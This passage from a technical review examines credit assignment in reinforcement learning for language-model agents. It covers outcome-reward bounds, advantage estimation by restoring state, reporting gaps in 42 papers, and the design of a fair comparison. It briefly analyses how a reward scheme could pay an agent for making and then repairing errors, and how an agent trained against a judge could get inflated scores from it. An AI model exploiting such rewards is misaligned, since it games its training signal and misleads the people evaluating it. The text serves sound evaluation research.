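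The left side is the error in the predicted reward of a new policy $\pi$. On the right, $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded runs, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. $C$, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes a particular action there to how often the policy that produced the data does. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant".

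With good coverage, the extra data needed when only total rewards are visible grows polynomially with run length, not exponentially, but the increase can still be large. To keep the same guarantee, the bound requires $n$ to grow with $H^3$, so making runs ten times as long means collecting 1,000 times as many. This is an upper limit, and the true requirement may be much lower. Jia and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on length can be reduced.

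These assumptions are hard to meet with language models. The true reward function must be among the candidates, and the data must cover what the new policy does. If the situation is the entire text so far, two runs rarely reach the same situation after the first few turns. Jia and colleagues point out, in discussing preference training, that coverage then has to hold for whole runs. If a new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to choose each of the 20 actions in some run, $C$ is at least $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. Coverage is easier to achieve in simulated households and shops, where the same states recur.

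The theorem also concerns a fixed set of recorded runs, whereas GRPO collects new runs as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies that case and gives an algorithm for which the amount of data needed again grows with the cube of the run length. But the paper also constructs a two-step task in which the number of runs needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters in the reward. With step rewards, it grows only with the square of the number of parameters.

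These results don't guarantee anything for GRPO, which isn't designed to recover step rewards from total rewards. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. Their conclusion supports better credit estimates as much as it supports CANOPY.

Both learners also pursue the same total reward. A penalty for repaired errors would change that total, so the theorem doesn't cover whether it would help. The paper also shows that rewarding each action with its advantage under a fixed policy does not change which policy is best, but rewarding it with the expected final reward after the action can.

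In the worked example, the chance of success is 0.48 after the error and 0.6 after either a repair or a correct first call. An agent rewarded with these values would receive 1.08 for an error followed by a repair but only 0.6 for a correct first call, so it could gain by making the mistake. If the rewards are advantages instead, the error and repair total −0.072 + 0.12 = 0.048, the same as a correct first call.

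### When data can reveal an action's effect

The accuracy of an advantage estimate depends on the comparison used to compute it. Zhang proves that we can get an unbiased estimate of an action's effect relative to an alternative by restoring the exact situation before the action, trying both options, and continuing each time with the same policy, limits and checker. The estimate is the average difference in reward.

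An error's measured effect depends on which action it is compared with. In the worked example, the effect is −0.072 compared with the policy's average action and −0.12 compared with a correct call. An agent's environment is hard to restore exactly, so Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical restarts to measure how much the results vary between them.

Without restoration, the data may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's proof uses a hidden coin flip, which a concrete case can stand in for. An agent submits a form with either the mouse or the keyboard. The page has two equally common layouts, which the agent sees in a screenshot, but the log keeps only the text. The agent always uses the mouse in layout 1 and the keyboard in layout 2, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this same log:

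| World | The mouse works in | The keyboard works in | Effect of choosing the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Both layouts | Layout 2 only | +0.5 |
| Second | Layout 1 only | Both layouts | −0.5 |

Someone working only from the logged text, actions and rewards can't tell whether the mouse raises or lowers the chance of success, even with a million more runs, because the logs would look the same in either case.

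GRPO's own update doesn't have this problem. The policy picks its action at random given its input, and training uses that same input, so a hidden fact can influence the choice only through that input. Credit methods that use less information than the agent had can have the problem. Examples are a judge that reads a summary and a method that treats two situations as the same because their descriptions match. Zhang therefore regards scores from judges and critics as predictions, which researchers should check against real restarts before calling them effects.

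### What published comparisons control for

Zhang also checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report about their experiments:

| Reported in the paper | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that credits whole runs | 40 |
| Test with the credit method removed or changed | 39 |
| Extra cost of the method, as a direct figure | 21 |
| Same model, data and budget for the baseline | 19 in full, 21 in part |
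| Variation between repeated training runs | 10 |
| Variation between repeated evaluations only | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

The figures missing from these papers are the ones most needed to judge small gains. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. However, the papers are not a random sample, and a missing figure does not mean that a method fails.

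Even a careful paper can be hard to compare with others. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports its score after 150 updates separately from its best score in 300, so a reader can see what longer training added. But its reward also subtracts 0.1 for invalid actions. If a baseline lacked that penalty, a comparison would mix the effects of better credit assignment and a different reward. CANOPY is hard to compare for different reasons. It reports its resource use in full, but it trains each version only once and tests no other credit assignment method under the same conditions.

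### A fair test

A fair test would start every version from the same model and give each the same total compute, including compute for judges, critics and restarts. It could reuse the three versions proposed earlier for comparing model sizes (plain GRPO, advantages measured by restarts, and a penalty for failed calls) and add plain GRPO with larger groups. TRIAGE's comparison at equal training time meets part of this standard but did not include larger groups. To separate the effect of group size from that of more sampling, two versions could each use 32 attempts per task, with one comparing each attempt with seven others and the other comparing it with all 31 others.

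Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. With five runs per version, a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between two versions. At CANOPY's scale, five runs would take about 13,500 GPU-hours per version, so a smaller model or shorter tasks may be more realistic. Researchers should also choose the checkpoint in advance, as Pu and colleagues did, instead of picking the one with the best test score.

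A success rate alone can't show whether an agent makes fewer mistakes, repairs more of them, or both, so researchers should report the error rate separately. They should give both the number of failed calls per run and the share of calls that fail, because an agent can lower the share by adding trivial calls. They should also count errors within successful runs and measure how often the agent recovers from errors they insert.

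When an error produces no error message, a human or a judge has to find it, and that judge should not be the one that supplied the training signal. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share mistaken assumptions about progress. An agent trained to score well with a judge would then get higher scores from that judge than it deserves.

The main scores should come from the agent without repair aids. Part of CLEANER's lead on AIME 2025 depended on its rollback, and a model that relies on such an aid may still write the same faulty first call. Every version should have the same turn limit, and a second test should use a tighter limit so that an agent that wastes turns succeeds less often.

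If large groups matched restarts on both success and errors with the same compute, developers would have little reason to estimate credit more finely on those tasks. If only the penalty reduced errors and success stayed the same, the choice would depend on how serious the errors are, since a crashed line of Python wastes a few seconds but a message sent to the wrong person can't be taken back.
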